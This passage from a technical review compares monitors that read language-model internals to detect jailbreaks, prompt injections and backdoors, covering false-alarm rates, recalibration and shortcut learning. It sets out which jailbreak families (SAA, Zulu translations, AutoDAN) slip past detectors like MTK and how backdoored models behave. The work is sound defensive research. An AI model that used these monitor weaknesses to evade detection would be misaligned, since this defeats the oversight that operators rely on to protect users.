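At each layer, SALLIE compares the input's hidden state with those of about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 attacks, all labelled, and finds the most similar ones. It uses three to 11 of these neighbours, depending on the model. The layer's score is the share of neighbours that are attacks, so four out of five gives 0.8. SALLIE averages the scores over the layers and raises an alarm if the average reaches the threshold. Unlike LCF, it doesn't require clean prompts to form a single cluster around an average. A small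 group of unusual but harmless prompts can count as normal if the collection contains similar ones.

SALLIE puts all attacks in one class, and most of its test attacks came from sources absent from the training data, so it belongs with the monitors trained on some attacks and tested on others. The text injections are a weaker test of whether it detects unfamiliar attacks, because the training and test prompts included different examples from the same collection. Azov and colleagues did not test backdoors.

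| Model | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 100% | 59% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini as a judge | 7% | 1% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 0.2% |

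Azov and colleagues set the thresholds so that no more than 0.1% of harmless validation inputs raised an alarm. On test data from other sources, the false-alarm rate reached 6% for text on one model and 11% for images on another. Detection also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On Gemma-3, SALLIE missed 1% of one set of image injections and all 140 in another.

Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to judge the inputs worked much better than SALLIE on text, but not on images with Phi-3.5. The judge generates an answer for every input, while SALLIE needs only one pass through the model and a search of its collection. SALLIE took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds for a text of 1,000 tokens. If the monitored model also answers the input, most of that time would be needed anyway.

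### Features that several backdoors share

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probe, built from a generic contrast without the trigger, reached an AUROC of 99.3% on Anthropic's own backdoored models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried a similar probe on other models and backdoors. They used a language model to help write 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you trying to deceive the user?", and subtracted the average hidden state for misaligned answers from the average for aligned ones. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice to users in a certain country, print a fixed threat, misjudge a text's sentiment, or refuse to work without a password.

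The probe's average AUROC was 0.40 to 0.67 on six models. A probe taken from the model with the jailbreak backdoor and applied to the others averaged 0.53 to 0.74. Both ranges are far below Anthropic's result, which suggests that the success of Anthropic's probe depended a good deal on the models it was tested on.

One of the probe's failures was on the password-locked version of Llama 3.1 8B, where its AUROC was 0.106. Reversing the sign of the score would raise this to 0.894. In this backdoor, the trigger is a password that makes an otherwise unhelpful model helpful, so the probe may have measured helpfulness correctly but still failed to detect the trigger. The other models did not show the same reversal.

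Mahmoud and colleagues got better results from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a hidden state into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. The lists in this study had about 16,000 to 131,000 features. A single feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of behaviour.

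To find the features that matter for a backdoor, the researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version, then ranked the features by how much their average values differed. Since the prompts were identical, any difference had to come from the changed weights. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

The researchers then changed these features directly. Suppressing one stopped the refusal backdoor completely, even though they had not used that backdoor to choose the features. Amplifying another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of trigger-free prompts. The features therefore affect the model's behavior and do not merely accompany the trigger. No single feature controlled every backdoor, though, and the one that stopped the refusals had no effect on triggered sentiment errors.

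For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues used the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor to train a classifier on prompts with and without that backdoor's trigger. They then applied the classifier unchanged to the other backdoors, so this method again trains on a known attack and tests on unknown ones. The developer needs a backdoored model with a known trigger, a clean copy of that model, and a sparse autoencoder trained for it.

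The average AUROC across the six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, but these averages overstate the method's performance because they include the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training data and use whichever of two classifier types did better on each model. Leaving out the jailbreak backdoor lowers the range to 0.56–0.79. The best single feature scored higher, averaging up to 0.87 on one model, but an operator without triggered examples could not know which feature to choose.

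The test was demanding because each clean prompt was a triggered prompt with only the trigger removed, so the classifier could not succeed by detecting a difference in subject matter. An AUROC of 0.7 under these conditions is evidence of a shared signal, but it is too low for an alarm that operators could rely on.

Two kinds of backdoor did not fit the pattern. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.52 for a backdoor that the researchers had written directly into the weights of Qwen3-8B. The other exception was a backdoor that the model had generalised from biased training examples. After being trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli content, the model favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions with a 2027 date. The five shared features hardly responded to this backdoor, and the features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew and Israel. Backdoors that switch a model into a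 different mode of behaviour may therefore share something that a narrow bias lacks.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Signal | Attack examples needed | Threats tested on language models | Extra computation | Reported false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuardian | Change in output when words are masked | None | Injections, jailbreaks, backdoors, misleading tags | 4–15 seconds per prompt on large models | None at a fixed threshold |
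| Functional attribution | Shared response to weight changes | None | Backdoors, quirky arithmetic models | 12–26 seconds per prompt | None at a fixed threshold |
| Hidden State Forensics | Activations in selected components | 400 to 1,200 per threat | Jailbreaks, backdoors, hallucinations | Under a millisecond | 0–1% (full version) |
| SALLIE | Similarity to stored hidden states | About 20,000 | Jailbreaks and injections, in text and images | Search of stored examples, up to 2 seconds for images | 0–6% on text, 0–11% on images |
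| Shared backdoor features | Sparse-autoencoder features | One known backdoor | Backdoors | One small network per prompt | None at a fixed threshold |
| Sleeper-agent probe | Direction from contrasting answers | None | Backdoors | Negligible | None at a fixed threshold |

Operators cannot rank these methods from the published results. Converting an AUROC of 0.95 into a detection rate at 1% false alarms requires the underlying scores, so UniGuardian's results cannot be compared with SALLIE's miss rates. Changing the dataset can also affect the results as much as changing the method. On the same four models, UniGuardian's AUROC for jailbreaks was at most 0.87 on one dataset and at least 0.96 on another.

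The studies also define attacks differently. Lin and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues leave out attacks that failed to change the model's behaviour, while Min and colleagues keep every prompt that contains a trigger. Excluding failed attacks makes sense for a detector that looks for an attack's effects, but it probably raises the detector's score, because a trigger that does nothing leaves less to detect.

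Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Functional attribution beat four hidden-state methods on the same backdoored models, and sparse-autoencoder features beat the generic probe on most of the models Mahmoud and colleagues tested. Neither comparison included LCF, so we can't tell from them how either method would do against it.

UniGuardian comes closest to LCF in the range of attacks it covers, but its tests have a similar gap. Lin and colleagues planted backdoors only in an 8-billion-parameter model and tested injections and jailbreaks on models without a backdoor.

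## How often does the alarm sound on harmless traffic, and what does that cost?

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its monitor catches 95% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 15%, which is close to LCF's performance on backdoors. The monitor flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks, but also 149,850 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 950 of the 150,800 alarms, or 0.6%, are for attacks.

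A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real but lets more attacks through. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, compared jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, none caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. In the same service, a detector with those rates would raise 10,406 alarms, of which 416 (4%) would be real, and miss 584 attacks.

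### Why rare attacks make false alarms so costly

If a share $p$ of requests are attacks, and the monitor has a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false. Raising the detection rate in the first example from 95% to 100% would add only 50 real alarms to the 149,850 false ones. At the same 95% detection rate, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 1,050 harmless requests for half of its alarms to be real.

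| Share of requests that are attacks | Real alarms at 95% detection, 15% false alarms | Real alarms at 41.6% detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 1% | 6% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 82% |

Computer security researchers met this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gives the serious consequences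 of errors as one reason why few operators used machine-learned anomaly detection on their networks.

Axelsson was mainly concerned with the person who responds to the alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If staff took 30 seconds to check each alarm in the example above, 150,800 alarms would take about 1,260 hours and 10,406 would take about 87. A slower automatic check could replace the staff, but with 150,800 alarms it would still have to process 15% of all traffic.

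LCF blocks every flagged prompt automatically, so no one has to respond to its alarms, but each false alarm blocks a user's harmless prompt. If false alarms occurred at random at a rate of 15%, someone who sent ten harmless prompts would have an 80% chance of having at least one blocked. At 1%, the chance would be about 10%. AI agents would run into false alarms more often, since they may call a model dozens of times to complete one task. Over 50 calls, even a 1% rate gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

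False alarms mostly affect people whose prompts differ from the calibration set, as the harmless Swahili conversations did in the experiment by Feng and colleagues.

### LCF's false-alarm rates

Min and colleagues set LCF's threshold with the aim of flagging 10% of clean prompts. That target is already high for a service with mostly harmless users, and LCF usually exceeded it:

| False alarms in the tests on | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
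|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (average of 14) | 12.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Injections in emails | 15% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| Injections in coding questions | 17% | 13% | 14% | 19% |

The rates for individual backdoored models ranged from 8.5% to 20.5%.

LCF flagged plain harmful requests more often on Qwen2.5-14B than on Qwen2.5-7B, but it also flagged more clean prompts on the larger model, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a threshold that was too low. The rest is probably real, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose from 0.81 to 0.94.

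### Why LCF exceeds its target

Min and colleagues attribute the excess to finite-sample variance, the chance error that comes from setting a threshold with only 200 prompts. This error has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or two percentage points. Measuring the false-alarm rate on another 200 clean prompts adds a similar error, which brings the total to about three points. But errors of this kind go in both directions, so about half of the rates should be below 10%. Of the 68 rates that Min and colleagues report for the full version of LCF, 65 are above 10%, one is exactly 10%, and two are below.

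The 68 rates are not independent, however. If several models shared the same clean prompts, one unlucky sample could have raised all their rates. The rates do appear to vary by group. On Llama-3, the single-layer version of LCF flagged 13% to 23% of clean prompts in every model trained to insult users, but 5.5% to 12% in every model trained to refuse. Still, one unlucky sample can't explain the whole pattern, because LCF also exceeded its target in the injection tests, which used emails and coding questions instead of general instructions.

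The leave-one-out step may be part of the cause, although Min and colleagues did not test this. The step refits only the covariance matrix, so each calibration prompt still influences the means and standard deviations used to score it. This makes the prompt look slightly more normal than a new clean prompt would, so a threshold based on these scores will be too low.

How much this matters depends on the data. If the differences were Gaussian, a new clean prompt would get layer scores about 1% higher than a calibration prompt, or 0.6 points higher on Llama-3, where a typical score is 64. That could cause many false alarms if clean prompts usually score within a point of each other, but very few if their scores usually vary by four points. Occasional extreme values would make the effect larger. A new value can lie any number of standard deviations from the sample's mean, but a value within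 a sample of 200 can lie at most about 14 away, because an extreme value also inflates the sample's standard deviation.

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich, 2019) demonstrated a related problem in regression. Cross-validation estimates a method's error by repeatedly fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Researchers often rescale all the data first, assuming this is safe because it does not use the outcomes they want to predict. Moscovich found that such steps can bias the error estimate considerably, in either direction. This supports the general concern about LCF but does not imply that its false-alarm rate would be too high.

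The leave-one-out step may not fully explain the false alarms. Its bias should be greater with fewer calibration prompts, but the injection tests, which used 80, averaged 15.1% false alarms, only slightly more than the 14.5% average in the backdoor tests, which used 200. The two kinds of test also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence. An operator could remove the bias, whatever its size, by setting the threshold on clean prompts that were not used in the fitting.

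### How MTK works

Min and colleagues did not test LCF on messages from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues used such messages to test four other detectors that read a model's internals. Of these, MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) is the closest to LCF. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed it to detect jailbreaks without training on examples of them (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026).

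MTK compares each prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests. At every layer, it takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and ranks the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to it. It then finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in the ranking:

$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

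Here $k$ is 10, and $m_j$ is the number of harmful requests that rank ahead of the $j$-th nearest harmless prompt. If no harmful requests rank ahead of any of the ten nearest harmless prompts, those prompts occupy positions 1 to 10 and their average position is 5.5. If 20 harmful requests rank ahead of all ten, the average is 25.5.

The averages from all layers form the prompt's trajectory. Zhang and colleagues expect a harmless prompt to stay near other harmless prompts throughout the network. They expect a jailbreak to be near harmful requests at some layers and then drift towards harmless ones, as its wording suppresses the model's tendency to refuse. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, learns what harmless trajectories look like and gives unusual ones a high score.

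Like LCF, MTK fits its anomaly detector only to harmless examples, but it also needs labelled harmful requests as landmarks. Using it therefore requires some knowledge of what attackers want, but not of how they will word their jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks made with GCG, the automated search for a gibberish string, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. A trained hidden-state classifier flagged 32% of such prompts, and a detector that queries a second language model flagged 55%. But a quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the test prompts with alarming words, so the 2% may not apply to sensitive questions from other sources.

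### Thresholds that fail on real users

Besides MTK, Tehabsim and colleagues tested three detectors that use other internal signals. GradSafe compares the gradient that a prompt produces with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states match a direction associated with refusals. The third was a linear probe trained on the same 1,600 reference prompts as MTK. For comparison, they also tested windowed perplexity, which uses only the text and looks for stretches to which a language model assigns low probability.

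They ran all five detectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, small models from 2023 and 2024. The twelve families of jailbreak included strings found by automated search, translations into Zulu, requests split into innocent-looking parts, persuasive rewordings, prompts that another model had refined over several attempts, and jailbreaks collected from real use. None of the attackers tried to evade the detectors.

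The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions written for training. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless messages from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. MTK flagged 11.6% of these messages on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral.

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise the false-alarm rate from the 5% target to about 9%, but most of the detectors exceeded even that, so chance alone cannot explain these false-alarm rates. The number of prompts was not the problem either, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower rate. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing WildChat messages with obvious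 signs of a jailbreak hardly changed this result.

The difference arises because Dolly contains tidy, self-contained instructions, while people also send chatbots fragments, role-play and long pasted texts. MTK and the linear probe also include some Dolly prompts in their harmless reference set. Other Dolly prompts therefore score as especially normal, and the threshold ends up too low for prompts from other sources.

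Axelsson had suspected a similar weakness in the intrusion-detection tests of the 1990s. When the testers introduced new attacks, detection fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suggested that this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same, so the tests never measured how the detectors would handle unfamiliar harmless traffic.

### What recalibration costs

An operator can correct the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on real traffic. After Tehabsim and colleagues did this with about 1,000 ToxicChat messages, MTK's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat messages was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But detection fell:

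| Detector and model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Average detection, Dolly threshold | Average detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Vicuna | 9.8% | 77.2% | 52.9% |

Recalibration changes only the threshold, not the prompts' scores. Real users' messages score higher than Dolly prompts, and many score as high as jailbreaks. To stop flagging those messages, the operator has to raise the threshold, which lets through every jailbreak that scores between the old threshold and the new one. With the Dolly threshold, the detector achieved high detection rates only by also flagging a large share of harmless messages.

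LCF differs slightly because its calibration prompts define what counts as normal as well as setting the threshold. Refitting all of LCF on real traffic would therefore change the scores too, and detection could fall by more or less than in the table.

Real traffic also contains some attacks, which someone has to find and remove before using the traffic for calibration. With 1,000 messages and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so one overlooked attack makes little difference. With a 0.1% target, the threshold depends on the highest scores, and one overlooked attack could raise it enough to let similar attacks through.

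### High AUROC with almost no detection

The averages after recalibration conceal families of jailbreak that MTK missed almost entirely, although its AUROC for them was high:

| Jailbreak family and model | AUROC | Detection at a 5% false-alarm target |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA, Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% |
| Zulu translation, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
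| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack, Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |

SAA places a request in a fixed template and appends a string found by automated search. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates automatically, and DrAttack splits a request into parts.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a low detection rate. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts but lower than the remaining 6%. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts is higher than every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them.

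When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the detection threshold on Llama-2, detection of SAA jailbreaks rose from 11.4% to 100%, while false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator who could tolerate slightly more false alarms would therefore catch the whole family, but would have to know about the family to know that lowering the threshold helps. On Llama-3, the near-total failure to detect SAA depended less on the threshold.

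The problem extended beyond MTK. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector and a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Nine such pairings remained when SAA was left out, and eight of those involved the Zulu translations.

The SAA prompts that Zhang and colleagues released all contain the same request, so the failure might have been specific to it. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore applied the attack to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but nearly all on Mistral. When the requests lacked the string that SAA appends, MTK caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3.

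On these two models, MTK rated a harmful request as more normal when part of the attack was added. LCF showed the opposite pattern on Llama-3, where it flagged jailbreaks far more often than plain harmful requests. MTK uses harmful requests as landmarks and LCF does not, so the two detectors measure different things. Perplexity, which is computed from the text alone, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, but on average it did worse than most of the internal detectors because many other jailbreaks use ordinary prose.

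### Detection with 1% false alarms

With a 5% false-alarm target, a service that receives a million mostly harmless requests would still block about 50,000 of them by mistake. Lowering the target to 1% reduced the average detection rates to these levels:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
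| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of jailbreaks. The linear probe on the same model had a lower AUROC, 0.938, and caught more than twice as many. An operator who chose between them by AUROC would have picked the detector that caught fewer jailbreaks.

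The best result, 41.6%, came with a measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, lower than the target. If that rate held, about 9% of the alarms in the opening example would be real, instead of 4%. But 0.4% is two false alarms in 500 messages, too few to distinguish the rate from 1%.

The averages also give each family equal weight, although the smallest has 19 prompts and several have 500. A missed jailbreak doesn't always lead to harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three gave help that someone could act on.

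Zhang and colleagues had reported a much better result for MTK, a 74% detection rate with 1% false alarms, but only for GCG, one of the attack families it detects best. With 0.1% false alarms, GCG detection fell to 19%. At those rates, a service with a million requests and 1,000 GCG attacks would get 190 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff might manage to review these alarms, about one in six of which would be real, but the other 810 attacks would go undetected.

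LCF has no comparable figures, because Min and colleagues report its detection rates only for the 10% target. At a stricter threshold, it would probably still catch some attacks, such as the email with an order to reply in cipher, which scored far above the current threshold. The jailbreaks that LCF barely caught at 10% would be the first it missed.

### How the reference prompts change what MTK detects

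MTK's results also depend on which prompts are in its reference bank. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new banks at random from the same sources while keeping the test prompts and the other random choices fixed. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across draws.

Zhang and colleagues released their code with one random seed for each model, which determines the reference bank and other random choices. When Tehabsim and colleagues compared about 50 seeds, the released seed gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on Llama-2. They do not speculate about the reason, but an operator who builds a new reference bank should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

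To find out whether particular reference prompts cause these differences, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful requests with prompts in the style of SAA. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful requests. After each change, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. The results are averages over three reference banks:

| Model | SAA detected, control | SAA detected, SAA-style prompts added | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, SAA-style prompts added |
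|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new prompts took MTK from missing almost all SAA jailbreaks to detecting all of them, but detection of the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, detection improved without a similar loss. On Mistral, the new prompts slightly reduced detection of SAA and made MTK miss most of the other jailbreaks.

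One reason for these side effects is that MTK measures how unusual a trajectory is rather than how harmful the prompt is. On the three models where MTK usually missed SAA, the SAA prompts had fewer harmful requests among their nearest neighbours than harmless prompts did. Adding SAA-style prompts to the harmful half of the bank gives these attacks harmful neighbours, but it also changes the rankings for every other prompt, which changes the harmless trajectories and therefore the threshold.

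This fix also requires examples of the attack, which an operator facing an unknown jailbreak would not have. Accidental changes to the bank can also affect detection. On Llama-2, three badly formatted entries among the harmful requests often ranked close to SAA prompts, and MTK's AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when a random bank contained more of them. Replacing these entries with ordinary harmful requests lowered the AUROC, so a routine clean-up of the reference data could make the detector worse at ranking that attack.

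## Is the alarm responding to the attack or to something that comes with it?

Three badly formatted reference prompts changed how well MTK ranked one family of jailbreaks. Trained probes are even more vulnerable to accidental patterns in their data, because a classifier learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. If every attack in the training data comes from a web forum and every harmless prompt from an email archive, a probe can score perfectly by recognising emails. Ordinary test data does not reveal this problem, known as shortcut learning, because the test examples contain the same coincidence.

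A monitor fitted only to clean data can't learn a shortcut from attack labels, because it has none. It can still raise the alarm over something that merely accompanies the attack. The tests that exposed shortcuts in trained probes can also show whether it does.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks or harmful requests. In standard cross-validation, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

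For some datasets, Fomin could compare accuracy on new examples from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
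| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The probe flagged fewer than 1% of them when its training data included other Enron emails and about 17% when it did not.

Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset from a single hidden state, and it was right 89% of the time. But single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts.

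Fomin tried to remove information about where a prompt came from by deleting the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identified its dataset. This lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely, with detection rising by 21 points on one set of injections and falling by 34 on another. Some of the directions that identify a dataset apparently also help identify attacks, so an operator cannot simply delete them. Six other standard corrections changed accuracy by a point or less.

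Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. Of the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the most influence on one version of the probe, 14 lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. Switching off all 14 hardly changed the AUROC, because other features compensated. Some of the held-out attacks may also be so different from the rest that any classifier would struggle with them.

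### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on much narrower data, using one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary instructions for each probe. On new examples from the same two sets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on all seven models, which had 4 to 72 billion parameters. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, their accuracy was between 0% and 43%. The paper reports a drop of 15 to 99 percentage points, but its detailed results show drops of 56 to 99 points on harmful requests and 4 to 21 points on an unfamiliar set of harmless ones. The probes therefore failed mainly by classifying unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless.

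More varied training data may help less than it seems. Fomin's probe caught 91% of AdvBench without training on it, but the training data still included HarmBench, a similar collection. When Fomin removed both, accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%. The better of Wang and colleagues' two probes had similar results on the same model, with 42% on AdvBench and 29% on HarmBench.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased them so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals, false alarms dropped to between 0% and 17%. The probes had evidently learned the sentence patterns of harmful test questions.

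The detectors had also learned to respond to alarming words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a collection of harmless questions containing such words, for example how to kill a Python process.

A much simpler classifier, which counts words and short phrases and uses nothing from inside a model, was right on 84% to 100% of examples from familiar datasets, and usually on more than 95%. A high score on this kind of test is therefore no evidence that reading hidden states adds anything, though this does not prove that the probes rely on the same words.

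When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they did not ask the models about the requests with the dangerous words replaced, so the models, like the probes, may have relied partly on alarming words.

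### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

Shortcuts can be harder to notice in tests of AI agents, where each example is a moment in a longer task. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined probes for AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents use banking, office, Slack and travel applications. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models.

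Researchers usually train such a probe on attack examples taken just after the agent has read an injection and harmless examples taken from other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections arrive at predictable points in the task and make the text longer, so the two groups also differ in timing and text length.

Kale and Vishwanath gave a simple classifier seven numbers about each moment, four for its position in the conversation and three for lengths of text. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Using position alone, it scored 0.80 to 0.86. The actual probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

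For a fairer test, the researchers compared versions of the same moment in a task, changing only the text. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill contains an injected block that orders a money transfer and is signed with the user's name. The clean version has no injected block. A second harmless version keeps the block and signature, but the message says only that a planning review has moved to Friday. A third contains an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The researchers also tested the transfer order as plain text, without the block around it.

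They then trained new probes with matched negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the attacks in everything the probe should ignore. These were clean twins and look-alikes, along with other moments from runs without an attack. They also added plain-text attacks to the positive examples. The table gives the share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold, as a median over the six models:

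| Text the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched negatives, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

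The standard probes did detect part of the injection itself, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. With matched negatives, the median rose to 0.98. Both kinds of probe scored close to 1.00 on the standard test, so it could not show this improvement.

The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. Adding clean twins to the standard training data reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes alone eliminated most of the false alarms on look-alikes but still left 37% of the twins flagged.

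In new applications, the improved probes raised few false alarms but also missed many plain-text attacks, partly because their scores were lower overall there and fewer attacks reached the default threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the improved probe caught 74%. A threshold this strict is above the scores of most clean twins, so it hides much of the shortcut, but not all of it. With a similar threshold set on the training applications, the standard probe still flagged 22% of look-alikes there, compared with 2% for the improved probe.

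The correction was also fairly specific to the signed block, the only format used for look-alikes in the training data. When Kale and Vishwanath began harmless notices with other typical openings, such as "TODO:", the improved probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. A developer who uses matched negatives therefore has to know which formats to match.

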